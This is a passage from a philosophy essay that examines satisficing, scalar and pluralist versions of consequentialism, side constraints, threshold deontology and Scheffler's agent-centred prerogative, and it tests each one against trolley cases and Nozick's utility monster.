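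Slote's examples, there and in a book the following year, are undramatic. Someone who has had a good lunch would enjoy a free chocolate bar, but does nothing wrong by not fetching one. A fairy-tale hero who is granted a wish asks for a pot of gold, although he could have asked for more. A hotel manager gives a free cabin to a poor family whose car has broken down. She picks the first one on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether another would suit them better.

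The manager might only be saving time. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for a way of choosing when searching takes time or effort. *Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell, 2019) describes this as, in effect, a means of maximising expected value. Suppose that checking a cabin reduces wellbeing by 2 units, and that each cabin is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the family. If the best cabin so far is worth t, checking one more brings an expected gain of (100 − t)²/200. This equals the 2 units lost when t is 80, so a maximiser should take the first cabin worth at least 80.

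Slote goes further and says that the manager may choose the cabin worth 80 even if she already knows that another is worth 95 and is no more trouble to prepare. Philip Pettit, replying in the symposium, called this "unmotivated submaximization", since the manager has a reason to choose the better cabin and apparently none to choose the worse one.

Slote's view is more attractive when no option is best. If the hero can wish for any number of happy years, every wish is worse than another he could have made, so every wish is wrong under the maximising rule. Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing game is similar, because another round always has a greater expected value than stopping, however many rounds the player has won. A satisficer may stop once the outcome is good enough. But this argument doesn't justify choosing less good when there is a best option and it requires no extra sacrifice.

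### Absolute and comparative thresholds

"Good enough" could mean above some fixed level, or reasonably close to the best the agent can do. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), calls these absolute-level and comparative satisficing. In the table, the fixed level is 50 and "reasonably close" means at least two-thirds of the largest improvement the agent could make, but both numbers are only illustrative.

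| Value now | Best the agent can reach | Absolute-level satisficing requires | Comparative satisficing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 60 | 90 | No improvement | 80 |

The two views agree in the first row. In the second, the absolute view is as strict as maximising, because even the agent's best effort leaves the outcome below the threshold. In the third, the absolute view lets the agent do nothing.

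Hurka rejects the comparative view because, if you could relieve many people's pain without sacrificing anything, it would let you relieve the pain of only some of them. He finds the absolute view attractive for pleasure and contentment, since we should help the miserable but needn't make happy people ecstatic. It fits achievement less well. A Bach or an Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold with little effort, and it seems wrong that the most talented people should then have no further duty to develop their talents.

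The absolute view is appealing partly because the benefits in Slote's examples are small. If pressing a button would give a contented stranger decades of joy and leave no one worse off, refusing to press it because the stranger is already fine would be hard to defend.

### Making a good outcome worse

The philosopher Tim Mulgan raised a related problem in 1993. In his example, Achilles can magically lift any number of people out of poverty, but he deliberately chooses to leave some poor, insisting that the result is good enough. Ben Bradley extended the objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). Suppose 10 units of wellbeing are enough and 20 will result if the agent does nothing. Satisficing then permits the agent to intervene and reduce the total to 10, which Bradley called the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

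He showed that the objection applies to several versions of the theory. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) quotes the formulas for the absolute and fixed-margin versions. For the individual version in the table, suppose that two people have 10 of the 20 units each.

| Version | An act is right if and only if | Why the agent may go from 20 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
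| Absolute level | Its total is at least n, or no alternative has a greater total | n is 10 |
| Fixed margin | Its total is no more than n below the best available | n is 10 |
| Proportional | Its total is at least a set fraction of the best available | The fraction is one half |
| Individual level | Everyone has at least n, or no alternative has a greater total | n is 5, and each person still has 5 |

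A higher threshold reduces the damage but doesn't remove the problem. If the threshold is 19, the agent may still destroy one unit for no reason.

Rogers considers adding a requirement that an agent not leave a situation worse than before. This protects what people already have, but not improvements that are on their way. If the total is 10 now and would rise to 20 on its own, the agent may still hold it at 10.

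Bradley also discussed a version inspired by the philosopher Garrett Cullity, which lets agents do less than the best only when doing better would leave them worse off. He agreed that this version forbids preventing goodness for no reason. But suppose an agent can gain one unit by making other people lose 11. The total would fall from 20 to 10, which is still enough, and leaving it at 20 would make the agent one unit worse off, so the theory permits the act. Bradley rejected the theory because of cases like this.

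### Mary and the sandbags

Mulgan made the objection more vivid in *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001). In his example, a trolley with ten passengers is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge over the track with two sandbags and a bystander called Bob, and none of her options requires her to sacrifice anything.

| What Mary does | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Throws the heavy sandbag | Nobody |
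| Shoots Bob, whose body stops the trolley | Bob |
| Throws the light sandbag | Two passengers |
| Throws Bob | Bob and one passenger |
| Nothing | Ten passengers |

Mulgan argued that a satisficer will call throwing the light sandbag good enough, since it saves eight people. But if one outcome is good enough, any outcome at least as good must be too. Shooting Bob leads to one death, while throwing the light bag leads to two, so the satisficer must also permit shooting him, even though Mary could have saved everyone by throwing the heavy bag.

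Turri, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* (2005), denies that the light sandbag is good enough. His theory combines two principles. The first is that an act is permissible if and only if it promotes a good enough outcome, relative to the alternatives available at the time. The second is that some permissible acts have alternatives that would promote a better outcome. He then adds a condition on "good enough":

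*To be good enough, an outcome must be no worse than any other that the agent could have brought about without giving up something that matters appreciably to them.*

Mary can throw the heavy bag without sacrificing anything, so no other outcome is good enough. Turri thinks requiring her to throw it doesn't make morality too demanding, because she gives up nothing.

Turri expects Mulgan to change the case so that Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy bag would paralyse her. Turri replies that his condition is only a necessary one, so it doesn't imply that throwing the light bag is permissible. He also finds it unclear whether Mary must accept paralysis.

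The condition has a worse implication here. Shooting Bob would still cost Mary nothing and would lead to one death, while the light bag would lead to two, so the light bag's outcome is not good enough. Unless Mary accepts paralysis, shooting Bob is the only act that could still be permissible. Satisficing isn't the source of this problem, since a maximising utilitarian also faces it if there is no heavy bag, but Turri's condition doesn't solve it.

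Mulgan argued against Turri that a theory isn't consequentialist if it defines obligations partly by how much they burden the agent. Rogers answers that this burden is itself one of the act's outcomes. That seems right, and whether the theory counts as consequentialist matters less than its verdicts.

Rogers proposes a stricter version of Cullity's condition, on which an agent may do less than the best only if the outcome reaches the threshold and doing the best would require a *comparatively significant* sacrifice. This rules out making other people lose 11 units to gain one. It also rules out shooting Bob, even if throwing the heavy bag would require a very small sacrifice.

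In the final version, Rogers also lets people ignore trivial improvements. Trent, who is relaxing on a bench, needn't walk to a snack stand for a candy bar, because the extra pleasure is too small to be worth the effort. The proposal survives Bradley's objection, but Rogers gives no formula for deciding which sacrifices are comparatively significant. If Mary must choose between paralysis and shooting Bob, we have to rely on the kind of intuition the theory was supposed to explain.

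### A ceiling on willpower

Chappell thinks satisficers should stop looking for a good enough outcome and limit how much of a burden people must accept. He calls the general structure Constrained Maximizing:

*An act is permissible if and only if it produces no less utility than any alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself.*

Suppose the greatest acceptable burden is 5. The agent can do 10 units of good at a burden of 5, 20 units at the same burden, or 100 units at a burden of 20. Doing 10 is wrong, because doing 20 is no harder. Doing 20 is permissible, and doing 100 goes beyond what morality requires. Nobody may reduce a total from 20 to 10 for no reason, since doing nothing would have been better and easier.

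Chappell measures burdens by the willpower an act takes rather than by what the agent loses. Imagine that giving away a large part of your savings would save many lives, but you have never considered doing such a thing. Now imagine that you set up the payment while sleepwalking, and a dream has already got you used to the idea. You would lose the same amount of money either way, but letting the payment go through seems much less demanding than deciding to make it. Likewise, exercise can be hard for lazy people even when they know they will enjoy it. His more precise principle is Willpower-Satisficing Consequentialism:

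*An act is permissible if and only if it produces no less utility than any alternative the agent could perform with up to X willpower, or with up to the willpower that the act itself takes, whichever is greater.*

The ceiling X, which comes from a separate theory of blame, is the amount of willpower a particular person must be willing to exert at a particular time to show adequate concern for others. Selfish people have a higher ceiling because they need more willpower to behave decently. If someone becomes kinder and needs only a quarter as much willpower to behave decently, their ceiling falls to a quarter of its old level.

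Some of the results are still severe. In one example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily removes his emotional attachments, and he can save either five strangers or his best friend. He knows that he will be devastated for the rest of his life if his friend dies. Choosing the strangers takes little willpower while the pill is working, so Chappell accepts that Adam must save them.

Chappell considers hobbies a more serious problem. Anyone who trains for a marathon could probably do more good with the same willpower, so the training seems wrong. He replies that using willpower only for morality would be extremely hard. But the principle applies to each act separately, so the difficulty of a lifelong policy matters only if it makes today's choice harder. Chappell accepts that people who could easily devote all their efforts to doing good ought to do so.

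### When a little more effort would do far more good

Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), argues that every version of effort-satisficing has counterexamples. He starts with a case from Joe Horton, in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Most people think that you may do nothing, but that if you sacrifice your arms, you must save both.

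All four principles in the table require an agent to do at least as much good as X effort would allow. They differ in what they require of someone who puts in more effort than X. The names are Slater's.

| Principle | What someone who spends more than X effort must do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Nothing further | You may save one child when saving both is no harder |
| Efficient | The most good possible at that level of effort | You may save one child when saving both is very slightly harder |
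| Revised efficient | The most good possible at roughly that level of effort | It requires either too little or too much |
| Restricted | Not pass up significantly more good for a similar effort | It depends on what "significantly" means |

Chappell's theory is a version of the efficient principle. It gives the right verdict in Horton's case, but Slater changes the case so that the second child has a cold you would catch, which makes saving both children very slightly harder. If you needn't sacrifice your arms at all, the ceiling is too low to require any of the rescues. The theory therefore permits you to save one child and leave the other to die, because saving both would take more willpower than saving one. Chappell himself says that doing a little good is never permissible when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so the theory fails by his own standard.

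In an earlier paper, Slater argued that the efficient principle is also too strict. It implies that even if you needn't take your mother out at all, it is wrong to take her to your favourite restaurant when going to hers would be no harder and would produce slightly more happiness. He accepts that a supporter could treat this as a minor wrong.

The revised principle compares acts that take roughly the same effort. Suppose a gift of £50 saves a child, each further penny adds a tiny benefit, and £100 saves two children. A donor finds any amount up to £99 about as hard to give as £50, but finds £100 noticeably harder than £50. She then has to give £99, which saves one child and pays for some toys, but she needn't give the last pound. If she must then compare £99 with slightly larger gifts, she has to give £100, but the same reasoning can lead her to £101 and so on, with no obvious end.

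The restricted principle lets you choose either restaurant. But if "significantly more good" means a large proportion of the good at stake, the principle also permits killing Bob when 1,000 people are on the trolley, provided that you aren't required to do anything and throwing the sandbag is slightly harder. One extra death is then only a thousandth of the lives at stake. If saving a life always counts as significant, people who give generously must keep giving whenever a few more dollars would save someone, while people who do only the minimum can stop there.

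Slater thinks dividing the extra good by the extra effort is more promising. This handles the two children well, but saving a life for a few dollars would presumably pass the test every time, so generous donors would still face endless demands. Slater himself objects with the case of a woman who would lose her legs whether she fetched the sandbag or the gun. She hates Bob so much that walking away from the gun would take enormous willpower. That extra effort makes the ratio low, so killing him is permissible under this test. Chappell raises the ceiling for malicious people, but only as far as adequate concern requires, which doesn't seem to include giving up one's legs.

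Chappell has another answer to the murder cases in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*. A killer is normally vividly aware of the victim, whereas people who don't give to charity rarely have anyone particular in mind. Ignoring a need we are vividly aware of shows less concern for others, so killing is usually more blameworthy than letting someone die. This explains many ordinary judgements, but it seems to offer little protection to people whose killer never thinks about them, such as the neighbours of a factory whose owner knowingly poisons their water to save money.

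### Better and worse without right and wrong

A scalar consequentialist avoids these problems by not drawing a line between right and wrong. Acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, according to how much good they do. Slote explored the idea in 1985, and Alastair Norcross is its best-known defender.

One argument for the scalar view is that any line between right and wrong seems arbitrary. Maximisers draw it just below the best act, so losing a penny in Utopia could be as plainly wrong as a serious crime, though less harmful. The line also makes no difference to what a consequentialist should want. Chappell compares Joe, who might give an extra $500 to effective charities, with Jane, who might give an extra $499. Joe's gift would do more good, so we should prefer it even if Jane's would take her from acting wrongly to acting rightly.

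Critics worry that a theory without requirements gives people too little guidance. Slote answered that a ranking of acts from better to worse can give plenty of guidance to someone who always prefers the better act. The theory can't help people who want to know the least they can get away with, but this may be more a fault in their attitude than in the theory.

Chappell thinks the maximising, satisficing and scalar views answer different questions, so a consequentialist can accept all three. He calls this deontic pluralism ("deontic" means concerned with duty and permission).

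| Question | Chappell's answer |
|---|---|
| How strong are our reasons for an act? | The more good it would do, the stronger they are |
| What do we have most reason to do? | Whatever would do the most good |
| What must we do to avoid blame? | As much good as adequate concern for others requires |

This gives the threshold between right and wrong the purpose of marking where blame begins, so it doesn't have to create any additional reason to act. However, the answer is only as precise as the theory of blame behind it, and Slater's case of the child with a cold suggests that the limit on willpower doesn't put the threshold in the right place.

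In *Rethinking Demandingness*, Case (2016) denies that satisficing and scalar views are inherently less demanding than maximising. He imagines a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone considers useless. The law requires a lot, but nobody has much reason to obey it, so it isn't demanding in a troubling way. Case concludes that a moral theory is demanding when it implies that we have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things.

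Case then applies this to the scalar view. Norcross says that a terrible outcome gives us as much reason to avoid an act as its wrongness would. So if maximising consequentialism gives us a decisive reason not to murder for profit, scalar consequentialism does too. Case adds that the scalar view gives us the same reason to donate all our disposable income to famine relief, so that reason is also decisive. He argues that satisficing can have the same result, because calling an act permissible doesn't weaken the reasons for doing something better.

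The last step of the argument is stronger than Case needs, because the reasons to donate only have to outweigh the reasons to keep the money, not match the reasons against murder. A satisficer who thinks our own interests supply reasons of a separate kind could deny that the reasons to donate outweigh them.

Chappell can't give that reply, because he accepts that we have most reason to do the most good. He can say that people deserve less blame on his theory. Case answers that this makes a theory less demanding only if blame can be fitting regardless of its usefulness, and if how demanding a theory is depends partly on when blame is fitting. Chappell defends the first assumption, and the second is plausible for anyone whose complaint was that maximisers condemn ordinary decent people. But his reply won't satisfy people who think it's perfectly reasonable to keep some of their money.

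### Permission not to feed the monster

Rogers and Chappell can both say that we may refuse to feed ourselves to Nozick's monster, because the sacrifice would be enormous and take extraordinary willpower. But on Chappell's pluralist view, we would still have most reason to let it eat us.

Satisficing helps much less when the person choosing has nothing to lose. Suppose an official has 1,000 units of food to divide. As in the earlier prioritarian example, each unit produces one point of wellbeing if it goes to any of nine ordinary people, and 1,000 if it goes to the monster. The greatest possible total is a million points, which requires giving everything to the monster.

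| What the official must achieve | Least the monster can get |
|---|---|
| A total of at least 1,000 points | Nothing |
| At least 90 per cent of the greatest total | About 900 units |
| A total within 1,000 points of the greatest | About 999 units |
| The best result possible without personal sacrifice | All 1,000 units |

The official can refuse the monster completely only under the absolute threshold, and only if that threshold is low enough. The proportional version has an odd advantage, because it leaves about a tenth of the food for the others no matter how efficient the monster becomes. The last row is Turri's condition. Chappell's principle gives the same result if the official would find every division equally easy to carry out.

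The repairs that answered Bradley's objection therefore bring back the problem of the utility monster. If the official feeds the nine people instead, she gives up 999,000 points without benefiting herself, which on this way of counting is a gratuitous prevention of goodness. She could say that a fair division is good in itself, but she would then be changing her account of what makes an outcome good, and a maximiser could make the same change.

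Even the absolute threshold does not limit an agent's duty to help a monster in agony if the threshold applies to each individual and the monster remains below it whatever the agent does. The agent must then do everything possible to help, as in the second row of Hurka's comparison.

Satisficing also permits sacrificing everyone else to the utility monster, because every version permits the act with the best outcome. To forbid the sacrifice, a consequentialist would have to rank its outcome lower or accept a side constraint.

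## Side constraints, thresholds and personal prerogatives

Nozick's answer to the utility monster was a side constraint, which holds even when breaking it would produce more good. In *Moral Constraints and the State*, the chapter of his book in which the monster appears, he distinguishes side constraints from goals. To add numbers to one of his examples, suppose a mob is about to kill five people in revenge for a crime, and a sheriff could calm it by hanging a man he knows to be innocent. If the goal is to minimise rights violations, the sheriff should hang him, because one violation is fewer than five. Nozick calls this view a "utilitarianism of rights". A side constraint applies to the sheriff's own act, so it forbids the hanging whatever the mob does next.

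Nozick finds the same distinction in Kant, who told people never to treat anyone merely as a means, rather than to minimise the number of people treated that way. Minimising that number would sometimes require using one person to stop others from using several.

Nozick's constraints are also negative. Forcing me to contribute to your welfare violates my rights, but I don't violate yours by failing to give you something you badly need. A theory could add a goal to such constraints, for example by requiring us to do as much good as possible without violating anyone's rights. Nozick mentions this structure but doesn't commit himself to any goal that people must pursue.

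### Separate lives

Nozick defends the constraints on the ground that people are separate. We each accept some pain for our own greater benefit, as when we go to the dentist. Nozick argues that imposing a loss on one member of a society for the greater gain of others is different, because there is no "social entity" that bears the loss and enjoys the gain. One person loses, other people benefit, and the person who loses has no other life in which to make up for it.

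John Rawls had made a similar complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that Rawls thought utilitarians take a principle that is rational for one person, accepting a loss now to avoid a larger one later, and apply it to a whole society as if its members were parts of one person. Rawls concluded that we should look for principles everyone would agree to under suitable conditions. Nozick went further and concluded that nobody may impose sacrifices on some people for the sake of others.

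Utilitarians can deny that they confuse many people with one. Thomas Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, points out that we need no "silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains and losses between people. We need only believe, for example, that it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a utilitarian can start from the general principle that it is rational to keep total harm low. Going to the dentist is then a special case in which all the harm falls on one person.

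Even if Nozick is right that a gain to you never compensates me for my loss, it doesn't follow that imposing the loss is always wrong. The five people facing the mob are separate too, and each has only one life. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, argues that the separateness of persons could instead support a ranking of outcomes that is sensitive to how wellbeing is distributed, which a consequentialist can accept. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes a similar objection, that Nozick's chapter slides illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". Separateness does seem to matter, because it explains why we should care who bears a loss, but not why concern for separate people should take the form of a constraint.

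### One breach to prevent five

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome. The paradox of deontology is that a constraint can forbid the act that would minimise breaches of it. In Scheffler's version, five people will each harm an innocent person unless a sixth agent harms another innocent person in the same way, and nothing else is at stake. If it is so important that people don't do this to one another, it is puzzling that the sixth agent is forbidden to make it happen less often.

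Scheffler shows that the badness of a harmful act can't explain why it is wrong to commit one such act to prevent five others, though this is the most natural explanation. Whatever is bad about the one act, such as treating its victim as a mere means or corrupting the relationship between victim and agent, is also bad about the other five. Saying that our duty not to harm people is stronger than our duty to prevent harm doesn't help either, because this only restates what we wanted to explain.

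A better reply is that inviolability is a status, which depends on what others may do to a person rather than on what actually happens. If the sixth agent were permitted to harm one person to protect five, nobody would be inviolable, including the five. If the act is forbidden, all six potential victims keep their status, even though five other agents are about to violate it. This reply avoids Scheffler's objection because further breaches don't reduce anyone's status. However, we can imagine another status, that of being someone others must rescue whenever doing so reduces the number of victims. A defender of constraints needs to explain why inviolability matters more than this.

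The Stanford Encyclopedia replies differently, arguing that the paradox assumes acts are wrong because of their bad results. Since Nozick rejects this assumption, he isn't contradicting himself. That seems right, but showing that such constraints are consistent doesn't explain why it would be rational to have them, which is Scheffler's puzzle.

### What onlookers should hope for

Chappell's newer version of the paradox concerns what the rest of us should want to happen. He introduces his paper on it, *Preference and Prevention*, in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. Suppose again that an agent could prevent five murders by killing a sixth person. The outcome with five murders scores 0, and an outcome with six unconnected murders scores −1 because it contains one more.

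| Outcome | Who dies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | Five | 0 |
| The agent kills one and saves the five | One | Below 0, if we should want the constraint respected |
| The agent kills one but fails to save the five | Six | At least −1 |
| The agent kills one for fun, and the five murders also happen | Six | −1 |

The third outcome can't be worse than the fourth, since the same six people die and the agent at least meant well. The second and third outcomes are therefore less than one point apart. This implies that once the agent has killed, whether the other five people live or die matters less than whether one more ordinary murder takes place, which is very hard to believe.

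The argument assumes that if the killing is wrong, onlookers should hope the agent doesn't do it. Chappell calls deontologists who accept this "robust". A "quiet" deontologist holds that the agent must obey the constraint but everyone else may hope for the best outcome, so the second outcome can score well above 0. Chappell doubts that a rule is worth following if nobody else can reasonably want us to succeed in following it. But some ordinary duties seem to be like this. A lawyer should keep a client's secret even when everyone else may reasonably hope it comes out.

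A puzzle by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk is harder for both kinds of deontologist. Adelstein, who summarises it in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, thinks that deontologists have no plausible reply. Three people are inside closed suitcases, one on a footbridge and two on the track below, where a train will hit them unless we push the suitcase on the footbridge into its path. Nobody knows who is where, and each person is equally likely to be in each place. Each has a two-thirds chance of dying if we do nothing and a one-third chance if we push, so all three would want us to push.

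If the constraint forbids pushing, it goes against the interests of everyone it is supposed to protect. If pushing is permissible, then opening the suitcases first would make it wrong, because we would find a particular person on the bridge who would object. We would know in advance that this person would object, whoever it was.

The second option seems better for deontologists. People can normally waive their rights, and all three have good reason to waive theirs while the suitcases are closed. A utilitarian may answer that everyone would also have agreed to such a policy before knowing their place in life. But a deontologist can reasonably give weight only to people's actual ignorance of their position, and not to ignorance we merely imagine.

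### Rewriting the constraint as a ranking

Some consequentialists try to avoid the paradox by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, in which the agent's own breaches count as especially bad. Nozick considered giving such breaches infinite negative weight, but he called devices of this kind "gimmicky" and thought a careful definition of a goal-based view should exclude them.

Portmore describes a version with finite weights, in which any harm that agents cause by breaking a constraint counts 500 times as much as it otherwise would. If each murder destroys one unit of value, killing one person to prevent five murders scores −500 for me and doing nothing scores −5, so the killing is wrong. If the killing would prevent 501 murders, doing nothing scores −501, and the killing is obligatory, not just permissible, at least when I have nothing of my own at stake.

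Giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes reproduces many of the verdicts of a side constraint, but people no longer have a common aim. Suppose each person's ranking assigns −500 to a killing they commit and −1 to a killing by someone else, and Ann can kill one person to stop Ben from killing five. The outcome in which Ben kills five is better than the one in which Ann kills one on Ann's ranking (−5 against −500), but much worse on Ben's (−2,500 against −1). The idea that it can't be right to prefer a worse outcome to a better one is about what is better impartially, so it doesn't support a separate ranking for each person.

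The weights also have to be relative to time. Suppose I could kill one person today to stop myself from killing five next year. The ranking would favour killing today, since that scores −500 and the five later killings score −2,500. A theory that forbids this has to count today's killing more heavily than my later ones.

Another objection, which Portmore takes from the philosopher Mark van Roojen, is that we may have to decide which acts are right before we can construct such a ranking, in which case it can't help us decide. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley objects to describing reasons in terms of outcomes at all. This turns a reason to keep a promise, for example, into a reason to bring it about that I keep it, and Hurley thinks this distorts what we were originally looking for, a good reason to act.

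Rankings like these may still be useful for comparing theories or handling risk. But Nozick's opponents wanted to explain right and wrong by the goodness of outcomes. If we choose the weight of 500 because it matches our judgements about killing, we are instead using judgements about right and wrong to rank outcomes.

### Constraints that give way

An absolute constraint has no exceptions. As Scheffler points out, an absolutist who forbids torturing a child must forbid it even if torturing the child were the only way to save everyone else in the world from being tortured to death. Absolute constraints also cause trouble under uncertainty. If it is always wrong to punish innocent people knowingly, it is hard to see how any country could have criminal courts, because a court that convicts on less than complete certainty will eventually punish some innocent people.

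In a footnote, Nozick asks whether we may break side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Threshold deontologists answer that constraints hold in ordinary cases but that we may break them when enough is at stake. Cook's thesis on threshold deontology discusses Saul Smilansky's doubt whether such a mixture of deontology and consequentialism still deserves to be called deontology.

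The legal philosopher Larry Alexander raises a more serious problem. According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he regards thresholds as ad hoc and arbitrary additions that rescue deontology from counterexamples. He also presents a puzzle about crossing the threshold. Suppose that we may kill an innocent person, Eve, only if this saves at least 1,000 lives. If terrorists will kill 999 hostages unless we kill Eve, we must refuse and let the hostages die. If the terrorists capture one more person, we may kill Eve, and all 1,000 hostages live. The original hostages should therefore hope that somebody else gets captured, and a passer-by could save them by joining them.

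It is also unclear whether the constraint stops applying altogether once the number of lives at stake reaches the threshold of 1,000, or whether each killing has to save 1,000 people.

| People we would have to kill | People we would save | If the constraint lapses at 1,000 lives | If each killing must save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1 | 1,000 | Permitted | Permitted |
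| 999 | 1,000 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 2 | 1,999 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 2 | 2,000 | Permitted | Permitted |

The first reading is implausible, because it lets us kill 999 people for a net saving of one life. On the second, a threshold is an exchange rate, like Portmore's weight of 500, which makes the sharp cut-off easier to accept. The case for killing Eve gets gradually stronger as the number of hostages rises, until one more hostage is enough for it to outweigh the case against. Nobody can say exactly where that point is, but the same is true of most moral judgements that involve weighing.

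But the exchange rate fits badly with Nozick's reason for having constraints. He denies that other people's lives can outweigh one person's, while a threshold deontologist weighs them at 1,000 to one. Nozick also compares people with tools. He says that if someone lends you a tool but forbids a certain use unless the gain is large enough, it is still a tool, even in that respect. By this reasoning, a person we may sacrifice for 1,000 others is still partly a resource for them.

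Huemer (2009) argues in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* that constraints with thresholds can make each of two acts wrong even though doing both is permissible. Suppose two prisoners, Carl and Dana, are in pain. One lever adds one unit to Carl's pain and removes two from Dana's, and the other does the reverse. If we may not harm one person merely to give another twice as much relief, pulling either lever is wrong. But pulling both leaves each prisoner one unit better off.

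Huemer thinks consequentialism gives the most natural solution, since each pull reduces the total pain. A deontologist can answer that we should judge the two pulls as a single plan, which harms nobody overall. This answer works if the same person will certainly pull both levers, but it is less satisfactory if a different person controls each lever and neither can be sure what the other will do.

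### A permission to favour oneself

Constraints forbid some acts that would produce the best outcome. A prerogative only permits people not to produce it. In Scheffler's version, each of us may give our own interests up to M times as much weight as anyone else's. Suppose I would prefer to do P, although an alternative A would lead to a better outcome. I may do P unless

loss to others if I do P instead of A > M × my loss if I do A instead of P.

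If there are several better alternatives, P has to pass this test against each of them.

For example, let M be 10, and suppose that giving up my weekend to help at a shelter would leave me 4 units worse off. I may stay at home if other people would lose no more than 40 units as a result, but I must go if they would lose 50. I am always permitted to go, so it isn't wrong to sacrifice more than is required. If helping would leave me no worse off, the right-hand side is zero and I must do whatever is best for others. The prerogative therefore doesn't permit the pointless destruction of wellbeing that was a problem for satisficing.

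Scheffler considered letting people do whatever they liked half of the time, as long as they produced the best outcomes the other half. He rejected this because it would divide each of us into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and because it would set no limits on what the egoist could do. A multiplier instead gives people's own projects extra but limited weight throughout their lives. It also reflects how people naturally see the world from their own point of view and care about their projects out of proportion to those projects' impartial value.

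A case from Portmore shows both the appeal of the multiplier and its weakness. Suppose scientists could use my blood to make a drug that gives one unit of wellbeing to each of eight billion and one other people, who are already very happy. They would need all of it, so I would die and lose exactly eight billion units. Utilitarianism requires me to die for a net gain of one unit. If the multiplier M is 10, I may refuse unless more than 80 billion people would benefit. The multiplier raises the number of people who must benefit before I am required to die, but their tiny gains can still add up to that requirement.

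### The rich uncle

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's prerogative permits people to harm others for personal gain, because it takes account of how much others lose but not of whether the agent causes the loss. The prerogative lets me give my own interests up to M times as much weight as other people's. Most people think I needn't spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If the money is worth 10 units to me and the stranger would lose 1,000, M has to be at least 100 for the prerogative to permit me to keep the money. Now suppose I could inherit $10,000 by killing my rich uncle. He would also lose 1,000 units and I would gain 10, so the prerogative permits me to kill him.

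In an essay he added to a later edition of his book, Scheffler replies that the two cases aren't alike. For most people, killing a relative would bring guilt, fear and the risk of prison, so they would lose little or nothing by not doing it. That is true, but it means that someone who feels no guilt and won't get caught has more permission to kill than a decent person. Scheffler recognises this difficulty, and adds that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they routinely kept their money. But this concerns a general practice, and the prerogative as he defined it applies to acts one at a time.

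His more promising reply is to change the prerogative so that people may favour themselves only if this doesn't harm anyone. I could keep my money but couldn't kill my uncle. Harming someone would still be permissible when it produces the best outcome available, so the new version avoids the paradox of deontology.

The change has some odd results. Scheffler describes Edward, who has three options. The first, which he likes most, has the worst outcome but harms nobody. The second has a better outcome and involves some sacrifice for Edward, but requires him to harm someone. The third has the best outcome but demands an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Edward may choose the first or the third, but not the second.

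Critics can also object that any reason for treating selfish harm as worse than selfishly letting harm happen would be a reason to accept constraints in general. Scheffler once found this objection decisive but later changed his mind. On his later view, a rule against harming people for personal advantage may have good enough consequences to justify the burden it places on agents, whereas a rule against harming one person to protect five doesn't have the same justification. This makes his position consistent, but it seems to miss why killing the uncle is wrong, which surely has more to do with the uncle than with the effects of a general practice.

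### Keeping the monster out

Nozick's constraints protect people when the monster wants their bodies or property. But in Chappell's case the resources belong to nobody, so giving them all to the monster violates no one's rights. Someone who accepts constraints but otherwise maximises total wellbeing would still have to give the monster all of them.

Public aid raises a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom argued that digital minds might have as strong a claim to state support as humans. Nozick can avoid the issue because he thinks a state may not tax people to help others. Most people who believe in constraints against killing do accept taxation, so they need a separate principle for dividing the money. On Nozick's view, failing to help also violates no rights, so a monster that had fairly bought all the food would be allowed to let everyone else starve.

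Constraints with thresholds give less protection. A monster might gain 1,000 points of wellbeing from each unit of food, while the food's owner would gain only one. If the constraint against taking the food multiplies the owner's loss by 500, the monster's gain is still twice the weighted loss. Raising the multiplier to 5,000 would stop this monster but not one that gains 10,000 points.

A better rule would let constraints yield only to prevent a catastrophe, never merely to produce benefits. Nozick's footnote suggests such a limit, since it mentions avoiding horror but not achieving anything good. A happy monster's gains could then never meet the threshold, however large they were. A monster's agony still could, if it were as bad as a catastrophe that befell millions of people. Anyone who thinks we may sacrifice one person to spare millions from torture would need a reason to treat the same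 amount of suffering differently when one being bears it all.

Scheffler's prerogative fails in much the same way as a finite threshold. If it lets me give my own losses ten times their normal weight, I may refuse to give up my food only if the monster would gain no more than ten times what I would lose. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. Such a limit would let me refuse to die for the monster. But in his original theory, everyone is always permitted to produce the best outcome, so my neighbour could feed me to the monster even though I may refuse to sacrifice myself.

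Some defenders of constraints argue that we need them because permission to keep one's life is worth little if others may take it by force. Scheffler is right that someone can consistently accept the permission without the protection. But anyone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice people to Nozick's monster, and not merely wrong to demand that they volunteer, needs the constraint as well. Even if we accept both, an official dividing food that nobody owns loses nothing by giving it all to the monster, and so has no prerogative to refuse.

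## Maximising with unreliable estimates

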